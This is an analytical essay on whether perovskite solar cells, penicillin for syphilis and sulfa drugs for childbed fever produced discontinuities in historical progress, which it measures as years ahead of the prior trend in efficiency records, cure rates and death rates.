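A solar cell's efficiency is the share of the power in sunlight that it turns into electrical power. NREL's *Solar Cell Efficiency Table Guide* gives the standard test conditions as light of 1,000 watts per square metre with a fixed spectrum, and a temperature of 25 °C. Under these conditions, a square metre of cells with an efficiency of 25 per cent produces 250 watts.

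The best-known history of these records is the *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The chart goes back to 1976 and covers about 28 types of cell. It includes only results that a recognised independent test centre has confirmed. According to PVBuzz, Keith Emery, who used to keep the chart, asked the test centre a list of questions before adding a record.

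Even certified efficiencies are uncertain by about half a percentage point. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) gives 27.8 ± 0.4 per cent for a silicon cell and 27.3 ± 0.6 per cent for a perovskite cell, so it isn't certain which was more efficient. The tables, published twice a year, require an area of at least 1 cm² for a record in ordinary sunlight, but also list notable cells as small as 0.05 cm².

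### Why two absorbers beat one

A photon can free an electron in a semiconductor only if it carries a minimum energy, called the bandgap. Photons with less energy pass through, while those with more still free only one electron and the excess turns into heat. A material with a low bandgap therefore absorbs more of the light but produces a lower voltage. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser worked out the best compromise, which gives a maximum efficiency of 33.7 per cent in ordinary sunlight. Silicon's limit is about 29.4 per cent.

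A tandem cell stacks two absorbers. The upper one has a high bandgap and takes the energetic photons, while the rest pass through to the lower one. In the usual design the same current flows through both layers and their voltages add up. Two cells from the Chinese manufacturer LONGi, both in Green and colleagues' tables, show the effect:

| Cell | Voltage | Current per cm² | Fill factor | Efficiency |
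|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 0.745 V | 42.6 mA | 87.5% | 27.8% |
| Perovskite on silicon | 1.997 V | 21.1 mA | 82.8% | 34.85% |

The voltage is measured with no current flowing, and the current is measured at zero voltage. A cell can't deliver both at once, and the fill factor is the fraction of their product that it can deliver. Multiplying the three numbers gives the cell's power output in milliwatts per square centimetre, out of the 100 that sunlight supplies. The tandem has half the current of the silicon cell but 2.7 times the voltage. pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells* gives a theoretical limit of around 43 per cent for this kind of tandem.

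### From 3.8 to 28 per cent

In a dye-sensitised solar cell, a thin layer of dye on porous titanium dioxide absorbs the light. In 2009 Tsutomu Miyasaka's group in Japan replaced the dye with a perovskite. Their cell had an efficiency of 3.8 per cent and soon failed, because the liquid in it dissolved the perovskite. In 2012 two groups, one led by Nam-Gyu Park and Michael Grätzel and the other by Henry Snaith, replaced the liquid with a solid and reached about 10 per cent. By January 2019 a Korean institute had a cell certified at 24.2 per cent.

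Silicon took far longer to make a similar gain. Live in the Future's *Perovskite Solar Cells Broke 12 Records in Five Months* gives 6 per cent for the silicon cell of 1954, and the later values come from certified tests:

| Material | Period | Efficiency | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 1954–1999 | 6% to 25.0% | 0.42 |
| Silicon | 1999–2026 | 25.0% to 28.1% | 0.12 |
| Perovskite | 2009–2019 | 3.8% to 24.2% | 2.0 |
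| Perovskite | 2019–2026 | 24.2% to 28.0% | 0.5 |

The record efficiency of perovskite solar cells has risen by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year over their whole history, and that of silicon cells by 0.3. Both records rose more slowly as they neared their theoretical limits, and the silicon record is now at 96 per cent of its limit.

The record efficiencies of perovskite and silicon solar cells are now nearly level. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports 28.0 per cent for a perovskite cell from Hainan University and 28.1 per cent for a silicon cell from LONGi. In March 2026 a shareholder of the company Huarou PV announced that its 27.98 per cent perovskite cell had beaten every silicon cell, as Peleg (2026) reports in *Huarou PV claims single-junction perovskite efficiency of 27.98%*. That claim was based on a silicon record of 27.9 per cent from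 2025. But PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* dates a silicon cell of 28.04 per cent to January 2026, so silicon was still ahead. LONGi has since raised its record to 28.13 per cent.

Tandems of perovskite on silicon went from 33.9 per cent in November 2023 to 35.5 per cent in July 2026.

### Why perovskites caught up so quickly

Perovskite researchers could borrow much of what they needed from earlier solar cells. The first perovskite cells used the titanium dioxide layers of dye-sensitised cells, and in 2012 researchers replaced the liquid with a solid that chemists had already developed for dye-sensitised cells. Researchers soon found that perovskite also works as a plain film between two contacts, which let them use designs from other thin-film cells. The Swiss university EPFL, where Grätzel works, appears on both the dye-sensitised and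 perovskite lines of NLR's *Best Research-Cell Efficiencies* (2026).

Perovskite cells are also easy to experiment with. A chemist can dissolve the ingredients, spread the solution on glass and heat it to around 100 °C, so a small group can test many recipes in a week. Silicon melts at over 1,400 °C, and good silicon cells need very pure crystals. The ease of working with perovskites drew in many laboratories, and about a dozen institutions in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia have contributed to the perovskite records on NLR's chart.

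These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. Some of the speed also came from starting late, because by 2009 physicists knew where a good cell loses energy, and the perovskite groups could work on those losses from the beginning.

### Did any perovskite cell come ahead of trend?

A cell can be a discontinuity in a record series only if it sets a record. The table compares the best perovskite cells with the best of the rest, which all use compounds such as gallium arsenide:

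| Series | Best without perovskite | Best with perovskite |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 47.6% (2022) | 35.5% |
| All cells, ordinary sunlight | 39.5% (2021) | 35.5% |
| One absorber, ordinary sunlight | 29.1% (2018) | 28.0% |
| Two absorbers, ordinary sunlight | 32.9% (2020) | 35.5% |

A four-absorber cell holds the overall efficiency record for solar cells, measured under light concentrated 665 times. Its efficiency is above the 43 per cent limit for a perovskite-silicon tandem in ordinary sunlight. The comparison favours concentrator cells, because their efficiency is calculated from direct sunlight only and leaves out light scattered by the sky. Green and colleagues estimate that multiplying concentrator figures by about 0.87 allows for this, which lowers the record to 41.6 per cent, still well above the efficiency of any perovskite cell.

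**Cells with one absorber.** Perovskite is about a point short of the gallium arsenide record for ordinary sunlight, and nearly three points short of the 30.8 per cent that gallium arsenide reaches under concentrated light. Even a perfect cell might not count as a discontinuity in this series. From silicon's 6 per cent in 1954 to 29.1 per cent in 2018, the record in ordinary sunlight rose by 0.36 points a year. At that rate, a cell at the 33.7 per cent limit in 2026 would be less than five years ahead:

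(33.7 − 29.1) / 0.36 − 8 ≈ 5 years

Progress slowed to no more than about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1999 to 2018. A cell with an efficiency of about 33 per cent would be ten years ahead of that trend.

If perovskites keep gaining half a point a year, they will pass the record of 29.1 per cent in about 2028. The first cell to do so will probably beat it by a few tenths of a point. The record will by then have stood for ten years, so that cell will be eight or nine years behind the trend.

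**Cells with two absorbers.** Here perovskites did take the record. NLR's chart doesn't show this directly, because it puts gallium arsenide tandems and perovskite-silicon tandems in different categories. The earlier record was 31.1 per cent in June 2013, according to Semiconductor Today's *NREL reports record 31.1% efficiency for two-junction solar cell under one-sun illumination* (2013), and 32.9 per cent in January 2020. That is a prior rate of 0.27 points a year:

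33.9% cell, November 2023: (33.9 − 32.9) / 0.27 − 3.8 ≈ 0 years

35.5% cell, July 2026: (35.5 − 32.9) / 0.27 − 6.5 ≈ 3 years

The second calculation treats every gain since 2020 as a single step and still gives a lead of only three years. Assuming steady percentage growth makes the lead slightly shorter.

The result depends on the starting date. A Japanese company reached 30.3 per cent in 1996, and from then until 2020 the record rose by only 0.11 points a year. Against that rate, perovskite-silicon tandems as a group are about 17 years ahead, but they arrived in several steps, and no single step was more than about five years ahead. Perovskites therefore brought a modest trend break in this series, from 0.27 points a year before 2020 to 0.40 since, but no discontinuity.

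A family of materials that starts below the record will usually pass it by a small margin. Suppose its efficiency rises by two percentage points a year, as that of perovskites did at first, and it sets a new best every six months. Each new best is then a one-point improvement, so the first cell to pass the old record beats it by at most one point. If the record had been rising by 0.36 points a year, that is less than three years of progress. To cause a discontinuity, a new family has to start near the record or improve in very large steps, and the cuprate superconductors did both.

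The record efficiency of perovskite cells at first rose by two percentage points a year, so a cell would have had to beat that trend by 20 points to count as a discontinuity within perovskite's own series.

Perovskite records can be frequent even when the highest perovskite efficiency rises slowly. Live in the Future counted 12 perovskite records in the first five months of 2026, but perovskites appear on five lines of NLR's chart, each with its own record. According to Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026), a tandem of perovskite and an organic material set a world record for its type in July 2026, at 28.04 per cent. That was more than seven percentage points below the best perovskite-silicon cell.

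### What the chart leaves out

The record perovskite cell has an area of 0.05 cm², which is a square about two millimetres wide. The record silicon cell is more than 2,500 times larger. It is hard to deposit a perovskite film evenly over a large area, and efficiency falls steeply between the cell and the module, the finished panel of connected cells. These are the figures from the mid-2026 tables:

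| Technology | Best cell | Large module | Module as share of cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | 26.4% (1.9 m²) | 94% |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 19.3% (0.72 m²) | 69% |
| Perovskite on silicon | 35.2% (1 cm²) | 29.4% (1.7 m²) | 84% |

Although a perovskite cell can match silicon on the chart, large perovskite panels produce about a quarter less power per square metre than large silicon panels.

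The chart can also hide progress on larger cells, which mattered most to manufacturers. In late 2024 the best perovskite-silicon tandems had an efficiency of 34.6 per cent at 1 cm² but only 30.1 per cent at 212 cm², according to pv magazine Australia's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2024). By mid-2026 the small cells had gained only 0.6 percentage points, while the large ones, now 261 cm², had gained 4.2.

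Lifetime is a harder problem. Green and colleagues mark the efficiencies of the perovskite cells and modules in their tables as initial values, or note that nobody investigated the stability. They hold some older technologies to a stricter standard. For example, the amorphous silicon cell in the same tables was measured after 1,000 hours in full light at 50 °C.

Light is one cause of decay. Perovskites for the top layer of a tandem often contain both iodine and bromine, which tend to separate under prolonged light, lowering the voltage. The team behind the perovskite-organic record added a molecule that hinders this separation, and their cell kept 90 per cent of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. A tandem of perovskite and CIGS, a thin-film material, kept 98 per cent of its 28.94 per cent efficiency over 1,000 hours, according to DexScience's *Partly ordered molecular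 layer enables efficient, stable perovskite/CIGS tandem solar cells* (2026).

These tests are short compared with the life of a panel. A fairly sunny place receives the equivalent of about 1,500 hours of full sunlight a year, so a 1,000-hour test represents about eight months, while manufacturers commonly guarantee silicon panels for 25 years. Panels outdoors also have to survive moisture and daily heating and cooling. Field data are still scarce, and Han (2026), in *Key Advancements and Emerging Trends of Perovskite Solar Cells in 2024–2025*, describes researchers as only beginning to focus on outdoor conditions. *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)* compares cells by the energy they yield during a stability test as well as by their efficiency. A chart of record energy yields would be more useful to buyers than the efficiency chart, but it would be much shorter.

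Tandem panels are starting to reach customers. In 2024 the British company Oxford PV shipped panels that were 24.5 per cent efficient, according to Patsnap's *Perovskite Tandem Solar in 2026*. In 2026 LONGi launched an ordinary silicon panel that was 25.2 per cent efficient.

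## Syphilis treatment from Salvarsan to penicillin

Syphilis is a bacterial infection that spreads mainly through sex, though a pregnant woman can also pass it to her baby. *Unintended Consequences of Life-Saving Pharmaceutical Innovations* (Beheshti, Cunningham and Eilam, 2024) divides it into four stages. In the primary and secondary stages, during the first few months, patients typically get a sore and then a rash, which clear up with or without treatment. In the latent stage, which can last for years, they have no symptoms. The tertiary stage damages several organs and can be fatal.

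The early symptoms of syphilis disappear on their own, so a useless drug can seem to work. The US Office of War Information's *Syphilis* (1945) reprints an October 1943 review by the American specialist John Stokes and two colleagues, who estimated that 40 per cent of cases are cured without treatment. Blood tests were a better check of whether a drug had worked, but a patient could test negative and later relapse.

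### Mercury, arsenic and fever

Doctors had been using mercury against syphilis for more than 400 years by 1902, when *The Treatment of Syphilis* (Ayres, 1902) recommended giving it constantly at full dose for about three years. Mercury could cause kidney failure, tooth loss and death. Stokes and colleagues thought that the milder, more popular forms of the treatment had little effect on the course of the disease.

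In 1910 Paul Ehrlich and Sahachiro Hata introduced an arsenic compound called Salvarsan, or arsphenamine. Ehrlich hoped that one dose would cure a patient, but relapses led doctors to give repeated doses, and then long courses combined with mercury or bismuth. By the 1930s the recommended American course was 30 weekly injections of an arsenic drug and 60 of bismuth. Estimates of the standard treatment's length range from about a year to 18 months.

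Arsenic was much less effective against syphilis of the brain. In 1917 the Austrian psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg began infecting patients who had it with malaria to give them high fevers. The treatment won him the 1927 Nobel Prize, according to *Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease in asymptomatic individuals*. *Malaria therapy for neurosyphilis at Mont Park Hospital for the insane* describes an Australian asylum that still reported using the treatment in 1947, two years after it first tried penicillin.

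By 1941 doctors could also give patients with early syphilis a whole course of arsenic in five days, through a slow drip into a vein. In one series, 81 per cent of patients had a satisfactory result after one course, and this rose to 88 per cent after some had a second. However, Stokes and colleagues estimated that the drip killed one in every 200 to 300 patients, compared with about one in 1,950 for the standard treatment.

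### The first penicillin patients

In 1943 John Mahoney of the US Public Health Service gave four men with early syphilis an injection of penicillin every four hours for eight days. Time's *New Magic Bullet* reported that no bacteria were visible in samples from their sores after 16 hours. Time's *Cure* reported that Mahoney's team re-examined the men six years later and pronounced them cured, although doctors usually preferred to wait ten years.

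A much larger study soon followed. By May 1944, 23 clinics had reported on 1,418 patients with early syphilis, most of whom received 60 injections over seven and a half days. The US Office of War Information collection includes the results for patients whom the clinics had followed for more than 38 days:

| Total dose of penicillin | Patients followed | Relapsed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 units | 46 | 28% |
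| 300,000 units | 138 | 10% |
| 600,000 units | 194 | 5% |
| 1,200,000 units | 191 | 2% |

The dose clearly mattered, but the clinics had followed only 113 patients for four months or longer. The investigators expected the eventual relapse rate to be four or five times higher, or 8 to 10 per cent at the largest dose. In October 1944 the US Army adopted a dose twice as large. No group in the study received only arsenic, so it could not show directly whether penicillin cured more patients than the older drugs.

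### Deaths from syphilis

AI Impacts looked for a jump in four measures: deaths, cases, the cure rate and the total burden of treatment on the patient. The series for US deaths is the longest, from 1916 to 2015. Its largest departure from trend came in about 1940, with a fall equal to five years of progress. Penicillin can't have caused that fall, because in June 1942 there was only enough American penicillin to treat ten people.

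But even a perfect drug could hardly have caused a sudden drop in deaths, because syphilis can take decades to kill and penicillin can't repair organs the disease has already damaged. Suppose syphilis kills people at an even rate between 10 and 30 years after infection, and from 1944 doctors cure every new infection immediately but can do nothing for people who already have the disease. Deaths then stay level until 1954 and fall by a twentieth of their original number each year until 1974. In reality doctors also treated latent infections, so deaths could fall sooner, but the decline would still have been gradual.

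The lag may also explain why deaths were already falling before penicillin, which AI Impacts found strange. Many people at risk of dying in 1940 had caught syphilis in the 1910s and 1920s, when arsenic treatment was spreading. At least two other causes are possible. The US Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, launched a national campaign of education, blood tests and treatment clinics in 1938. The bacterium may also have become less harmful. A British psychiatrist found that general paralysis, a form of late syphilis that destroys the mind, had begun to decline before either malaria therapy or penicillin. Nobody has separated these effects in the US death figures.

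In *Penicillin and syphilis*, Grace (2015) did not look for a jump in life expectancy, because even at its height syphilis was too rare for its disappearance in one year to make a visible difference.

### Reported cases

US syphilis cases fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years, or roughly 10 per cent a year. The largest change AI Impacts found, in 1944, was equal to four years of progress. That estimate is of very little use, because AI Impacts found no case data from before 1941. Beheshti and colleagues put the peak at 447 cases per 100,000 people in 1943, so the three years before mass production of penicillin show no overall progress to compare with the later fall.

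The figures also count diagnoses at every stage of the disease, not just new infections, so they include people who had caught it years earlier. Parran's campaign and the wartime army both tested many people without symptoms. Some of the 1943 peak may therefore be a backlog of old infections, and some of the later fall may have come from clearing that backlog.

### Cure rates

AI Impacts cites a 1962 review by R. R. Willcox for cure rates of above 90 per cent among patients who completed the arsenic and bismuth treatment and 85 per cent for early penicillin treatment. AI Impacts concludes that penicillin was probably no better at curing those who finished treatment.

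The arsenic figure has independent support. Johns Hopkins Hospital re-examined 551 patients at least five years after their treatment ended. Of those treated without interruption for the first year, 90.4 per cent were cured.

The penicillin figure is harder to interpret because it is the share of patients with a negative blood test after 11 months, and some people still test positive after successful treatment. In the Johns Hopkins series, about 15 per cent had a lasting positive test but no other sign of disease, so the cure rate could be much higher than an 85 per cent negative rate suggests. On the other hand, Stokes and colleagues considered at least two years of observation necessary, because most relapses occur within that time.

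Willcox also reported that the rate fell to 60 per cent after May 1944. AI Impacts quotes this in a note but doesn't use it in its comparison. The data therefore don't show whether penicillin at first cured a larger or smaller share of those who completed treatment.

### Completion multiplied by cure

Willcox cites an estimate that only about a quarter of patients received enough arsenic and bismuth for a cure, while nearly all could complete a course of penicillin. A better measure of what happened to the people who started treatment is

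successfully treated = share who complete treatment × share of those who are cured

Taking "nearly all" to mean 95 per cent gives

Arsenic and bismuth: 0.25 × 0.90 ≈ 23 per cent

Penicillin: 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81 per cent

By this measure penicillin was about 3.6 times as successful, though the cure rate alone shows none of this gain. With Willcox's later figure of 60 per cent, it was still 2.5 times as successful. Grace guessed that a fourfold gain would be worth at least thirty years of progress, if there had been little improvement since Salvarsan.

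Grace was puzzled that so many patients abandoned treatment for a disease that could kill them. One reason is that they felt well. One or two injections of arsenic usually made the sores non-infectious for a month or more, and the symptoms would have cleared up eventually without treatment. The remaining injections meant a year of weekly visits and a risk of serious side effects, all to protect against an illness that might appear decades later.

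The simple product leaves out the many people who stopped treatment early but still recovered. Stokes and colleagues estimated that a little treatment raised the share cured from 40 per cent to between 60 and 70 per cent. If that applies to the three-quarters who dropped out, the old treatment's overall recovery rate was 68 to 75 per cent, compared with about 84 per cent for penicillin. On these figures, penicillin reduced the share of patients left uncured by between a third and a half.

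A rough calculation shows how much the measured lead depends on this choice. Suppose that mercury cured nobody and that success rose in a straight line from Salvarsan's introduction in 1910 to 1943. For patients who completed treatment and were cured, the prior rate is 0.68 percentage points a year:

(81 − 22.5) / 0.68 − 1 ≈ 85 years

The table compares this with two other ways of measuring the lead. The second row counts everyone who recovers, so it starts from 40 per cent in 1910. The third assumes that 95 per cent of patients also completed the five-day drip.

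| What is compared | Before penicillin | Penicillin | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed and cured, standard course | 23% | 81% | 85 |
| All recoveries, standard course | 68–75% | 84% | 8–19 |
| Completed and cured, five-day drip | 77–84% | 81% | about 0 |

None of these leads is reliable, because nobody recorded yearly figures and the completion rate for arsenic comes from a single source. If mercury already had a success rate of 10 per cent by 1910, the first lead would be more than 150 years. Penicillin was probably a discontinuity in how many patients ordinary clinics treated successfully, but not in how many doctors could treat successfully in a hospital.

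Penicillin treatment took seven and a half days, a little longer than the drip's five, but the important difference was safety. At the drip's death rate, five to seven of the 1,418 penicillin patients would have died from the treatment, but none had a reaction serious enough to interrupt it. The study was too small to prove that penicillin was safer than the standard arsenic course, which killed one patient in 1,950 and so would have caused fewer than one death on average in a group this size.

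At first, however, hospital nurses had to give an injection every three hours, day and night, which the investigators considered unsuitable for mass use. Outpatient treatment became practical in 1945, when doctors began using a mixture of penicillin, oil and beeswax.

### Was Salvarsan the real jump?

AI Impacts doubts that penicillin was a large jump, partly because Salvarsan had been such an advance thirty years earlier. As evidence, it mistakenly says that Salvarsan won Ehrlich a Nobel Prize, relying on a 2012 history of syphilis. Ehrlich received the prize in 1908 for work on immunity, two years before Salvarsan came into use.

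Doctors' records provide better evidence. *The Laboratory Diagnosis of Syphilis* (1910) describes 12 patients who had completed a course of earlier arsenic drugs. Only one had a negative blood test afterwards, and that patient might have tested negative before treatment too. A medical journal's *Editorial*, written after several years of experience with Salvarsan, reported that mercury had never produced such uniform results or so many lasting negative tests. In 1943 Stokes and colleagues wrote that arsphenamine alone cured a large share of early cases, while no claim for mercury or bismuth alone had survived careful evaluation.

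Not all doctors at the time preferred Salvarsan to the older treatments. Quinton (1911), in *The Treatment of Syphilis*, warned of bad results with Salvarsan even in carefully selected patients, and thought the older methods slow but sure.

Salvarsan may also have reduced new infections about as much as penicillin later did. In the 1920s the dermatologist Josef Jadassohn asked specialists in several countries how much Salvarsan had reduced new cases. Estimates ranged from 25 per cent in Norway to 75 or 80 per cent in Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands. The highest estimates match the US decline after 1941. But these estimates were opinions, and the First World War had disrupted sexual behaviour and medical records, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

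Salvarsan is more likely than penicillin to have been a jump in the ability to cure syphilis, but we can't calculate the size of the jump. Nobody measured mercury's cure rate over time, and if it had barely improved in four centuries, the earlier rate of improvement would be too close to zero to compare against. Some of the progress came after 1910, as doctors learned how much of the drug to give. Infectious sores returned in up to 64 per cent of patients who had only a few injections, but in about 4 per cent of those who had 20 injections of an arsenic drug and 20 of a heavy metal.

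### How behaviour changes the number of cases

Penicillin still cures syphilis, but the disease has returned. The US rate fell to 11.2 cases per 100,000 people in 2000, then rose more than fivefold to 62.2 in 2022. Beheshti and colleagues attribute much of the early increase to the combination drug therapy that made HIV a manageable infection from 1996. People had less reason to fear HIV, so they may have taken more sexual risks. The therapy also kept alive many people who could later catch syphilis.

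To test this, they compared states that had many AIDS cases before 1996 with states that had few. Men were much more likely than women to have HIV, so if the therapy was responsible, the gap between men's and women's syphilis rates should have widened most in the states with many AIDS cases. It did, starting about four years after the therapy arrived. Using women as a comparison group removes the effect of local health campaigns, as long as the campaigns affected both sexes equally.

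HealthDay's *Introduction of HAART Partially Responsible for Resurgence in Syphilis* gives the results of the study as published in 2026. An increase of one standard deviation in a state's earlier AIDS prevalence raised its syphilis rate by 17.8 per cent. Without HAART, there would have been 81 per cent fewer cases between 1996 and 2008. The second figure is less certain, because the researchers calculated the equivalent figure in their 2024 draft by setting every state's earlier AIDS prevalence to zero. They also couldn't say how much of the increase came from riskier behaviour, since in the draft, people whom HAART had saved from dying of AIDS could account for between 7 and 84 per cent of the extra cases.

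The most recent US figures are mixed. Cases in the two most infectious stages fell by 22 per cent in 2024, according to CIDRAP's *CDC data show declines in sexually transmitted infections, rise in newborn syphilis*. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2025) counted nearly 4,000 cases in newborns that year, compared with 495 in 2015. Comparisons with later years will be harder, because since 2026 the CDC has published only confirmed and probable syphilis cases, which may lower the count even if infections stay the same.

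## Sulfa drugs and the fall in deaths after 1937

Childbed fever, a bacterial infection of the genital tract after birth, kills much faster than syphilis, so a drug that cures it should lower the death rate almost at once. Sulfa drugs, or sulfonamides, did so after they came into use in the mid-1930s. But deaths in childbirth had barely fallen in the decades before, so the years-ahead formula would divide by earlier progress that was close to zero.

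### From a red dye to a cheap drug

Bacteria need folate, a B vitamin, to copy their DNA, and many of them make it from a smaller molecule called PABA. Sulfa drugs resemble PABA so closely that they block the enzyme that normally processes it. Without new folate the bacteria stop multiplying, and the patient's immune system can destroy them. People get their folate from food, so the drugs don't deprive human cells of it.

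In December 1932, Gerhard Domagk of the German company Bayer tested a new red dye. Loudon (2002) describes the experiment in *The use of historical controls and concurrent controls to assess the effects of sulphonamides*. The dye had no effect in a laboratory dish on streptococci, the bacteria behind most fatal cases of childbed fever, but Domagk still infected 26 mice and gave 12 of them the dye. All 12 survived, and the other 14 died within four days. If the dye had done nothing, the chance that all 14 deaths would fall among the untreated mice was about one in ten million.

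Domagk did not publish the result until 1935. Bayer called the dye Prontosil and refused to supply it to the Pasteur Institute in Paris, so the scientists there made their own. They suggested that the body splits the dye in two and that the colourless half, sulfanilamide, attacks the bacteria. This would explain why the intact dye had failed in the dish. A chemist had described sulfanilamide in a doctoral thesis in 1908, so nobody could patent it. It was also cheaper to make than Prontosil, and many companies were soon selling it.

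### Colebrook's patients

Leonard Colebrook ran a research unit at Queen Charlotte's, a London maternity hospital. In 1936 he and Meave Kenny reported on 38 women with childbed fever whom they had treated with Prontosil. Three of them (8 per cent) had died. Ten of the last 38 patients before the drug arrived had died, as had nine of the 38 before them. The next 26 women to receive Prontosil all survived. The fatality rate with the drug was then 4.7 per cent (3 of 64), compared with 25 per cent (19 of 76) before it.

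From 1931 to 1934 the hospital's yearly fatality rate had varied between 18 and 29 per cent. Even if the true rate had been 18 per cent, the chance of three or fewer deaths among 64 patients would have been about one in 600. *The Lancet* wrote that earlier attempts to treat bacterial infections with chemicals had been so discouraging that a clear success was "almost totally unexpected".

Doctors adopted the drugs quickly. A Gloucestershire doctor who read about the dye telephoned London for a sample, collected it from a train and injected a nearly comatose patient, who recovered. By December 1937 British general practitioners were already using sulfa drugs widely. In the United States, newspapers reported in December 1936 that a sulfa drug had cured President Roosevelt's son of a severe throat infection, and use spread rapidly in 1937.

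Other infections also became less deadly. According to a 1943 editorial that Loudon cites, sulfa drugs had cut the fatality rate of meningococcal meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain, from 70 to 20 per cent.

### How many deaths the drugs prevented

Some of the fall in deaths after 1937 might have happened without sulfa drugs. In *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010) tried to separate the drugs' effect from this other progress in the United States. They examined deaths from childbirth, pneumonia and scarlet fever, which the drugs might affect, and tested whether the level and slope of the death rates changed in 1937, an approach similar to interrupted time series analysis. They also compared these causes with diseases that the drugs could not treat, such as tuberculosis.

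In an invented example, maternal deaths fall by 40 per cent while tuberculosis deaths fall by 20 per cent. If both would otherwise have fallen equally, maternal deaths would have dropped to 80 per cent of their old level without the drugs, but dropped to 60 per cent. The drugs therefore cut them by a quarter. The actual estimates, for 1937 to 1943, are:

| Outcome | Effect of sulfa drugs |
|---|---|
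| Maternal mortality | 24–36% lower |
| Pneumonia mortality | 17–32% lower |
| Scarlet fever mortality | 52–65% lower |
| Mortality from all causes | 2–3% lower |
| Life expectancy at birth | 0.4–0.7 years higher |

The comparison is necessary because tuberculosis deaths were also falling. Figures in *Mortality in the United States, 1900-1950* (Gordon, 1953) imply a decline of almost 4 per cent a year between 1930 and 1945.

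Sulfa drugs had a small effect on total deaths because most people died of causes the drugs did not treat. The overall US death rate fell from 17.2 per 1,000 people in 1900 to 9.6 in 1950, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Sulfa drugs lowered the rate by 2 to 3 per cent, which equals about two years of decline at that pace.

### When the prior trend is flat

In England and Wales, 19.5 women died of childbed fever per 10,000 births in 1934. According to Loudon, the rate had been at about that level since the middle of the nineteenth century. It fell to 5.4 in 1940 and to less than 3 by 1944. The prior rate of improvement was close to zero and may have been slightly negative, so the lead over the prior trend, measured in years, has no upper limit.

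American figures, which cover all maternal deaths, show how unstable the result can be. CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* puts the rate at the start of the century at between 60 and 90 deaths per 10,000 births. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Live Births, Deaths, Infant Deaths, and Maternal Deaths* (2003) gives 66.1 for 1931, 56.8 for 1936 and 48.9 for 1937. On a logarithmic scale, the lead of the 1937 figure depends almost entirely on where the trend starts:

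| Start of the trend | Decline per year up to 1936 | Lead in 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 3.0% | 4 years |
| 1900, if the rate was 90 | 1.3% | 11 years |
| 1900, if the rate was 60 | 0.15% | 97 years |

AI Impacts measures against the current trend, here the decline of the 1930s, so its method would give about four years. Deaths from childbed fever in England and Wales had no such decline, so they require a different test.

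Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model can be used to estimate how far the rate would have moved by chance. In that model, yearly shocks of 10 per cent add up to a standard deviation of about 0.24 in the logarithm of the rate over six years. The fall from 19.5 to 5.4 is 1.28 on the same scale, more than five times as much. With shocks of 20 per cent, it would still be 2.6 standard deviations. These shock sizes are guesses, but a national death rate that had stayed level for generations probably didn't vary by more than that from year to year.

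The same model gives a lower limit for the lead. With 10 per cent shocks, 84 years of level data would still be compatible with an underlying improvement of about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, the 1940 rate was about 50 years ahead of trend. "At least 50 years" is therefore a defensible figure for the whole fall, but any single number in the hundreds or thousands would be the result of chance variation in the early data.

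The US death rate from influenza and pneumonia fluctuated widely from 1900 to 1937, but Gordon reports that it never fell below 95.7 per 100,000 people. In 1938 it was 80.4, or 16 per cent below the previous minimum. A mild influenza season may explain some of that drop, since British doctors published their first trial of sulfapyridine, an early sulfa drug for pneumonia, only that year. But the rate kept falling, by more than 7 per cent a year, and reached 31.3 in 1950.

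### A jump for patients, a trend break for the population

Yearly US figures can be used to separate a sudden drop in maternal mortality from a change in its rate of decline. Maternal mortality fell by 3 per cent a year from 1931 to 1936, by 14 per cent in 1937 and by 11 per cent in 1938. It then fell by 7 per cent a year until 1940, when it was 37.6 per 10,000 births. If it had fallen by 7 per cent a year from 1936, it would have been 42.4 in 1940. The actual figure was 11 per cent lower, which is a rough measure of the one-time drop.

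There was both a jump and a trend break, but the jump equaled only about four years of earlier progress, well short of a discontinuity. The trend break was larger, since the rate of decline more than doubled. By 1940 the death rate was 25 per cent below the level projected from the 1931–36 trend, which is close to the lower estimate from Jayachandran and colleagues.

At Queen Charlotte's Hospital, the fatality rate had shown no clear trend and then fell by four-fifths within about a year. This was clearly a jump, but because the earlier trend was flat, it again cannot be expressed as a precise number of years of progress. Deaths across the country fell faster than before but more gradually than at the hospital, because doctors took time to learn about the drugs and chemists kept producing new ones.

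Deaths from infectious diseases as a whole show the same break in trend. Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999), in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States*, found that these deaths fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980. The decline averaged 8.2 per cent a year between 1938 and 1952. Their figures imply an average of a little under 3 per cent a year over the rest of the period from 1900 to 1980.

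Each year of the fast period therefore brought roughly three years of progress at the slower pace. A typical year brought far less than ten years of progress, but by 1952 the decline was about 30 years ahead of where the slower pace would have put it. Sulfa drugs began this period but can't account for all of it, because penicillin started to become available around 1944 and tuberculosis mortality dropped sharply after 1945.

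### Were the streptococci getting weaker?

Colebrook worried most that the bacteria had become less dangerous just as the drug arrived. His trial compared treated patients with earlier ones, so it couldn't exclude this. Some other hospitals saw signs of weaker streptococci. Frank Gibberd, a surgeon who reviewed the results in 1937, pointed to a London hospital where deaths from childbed fever had fallen without sulfa drugs, but that fall was slight and had taken several years. Colebrook found it more convincing that women with both blood poisoning and peritonitis recovered within days, because such patients had almost always died before.

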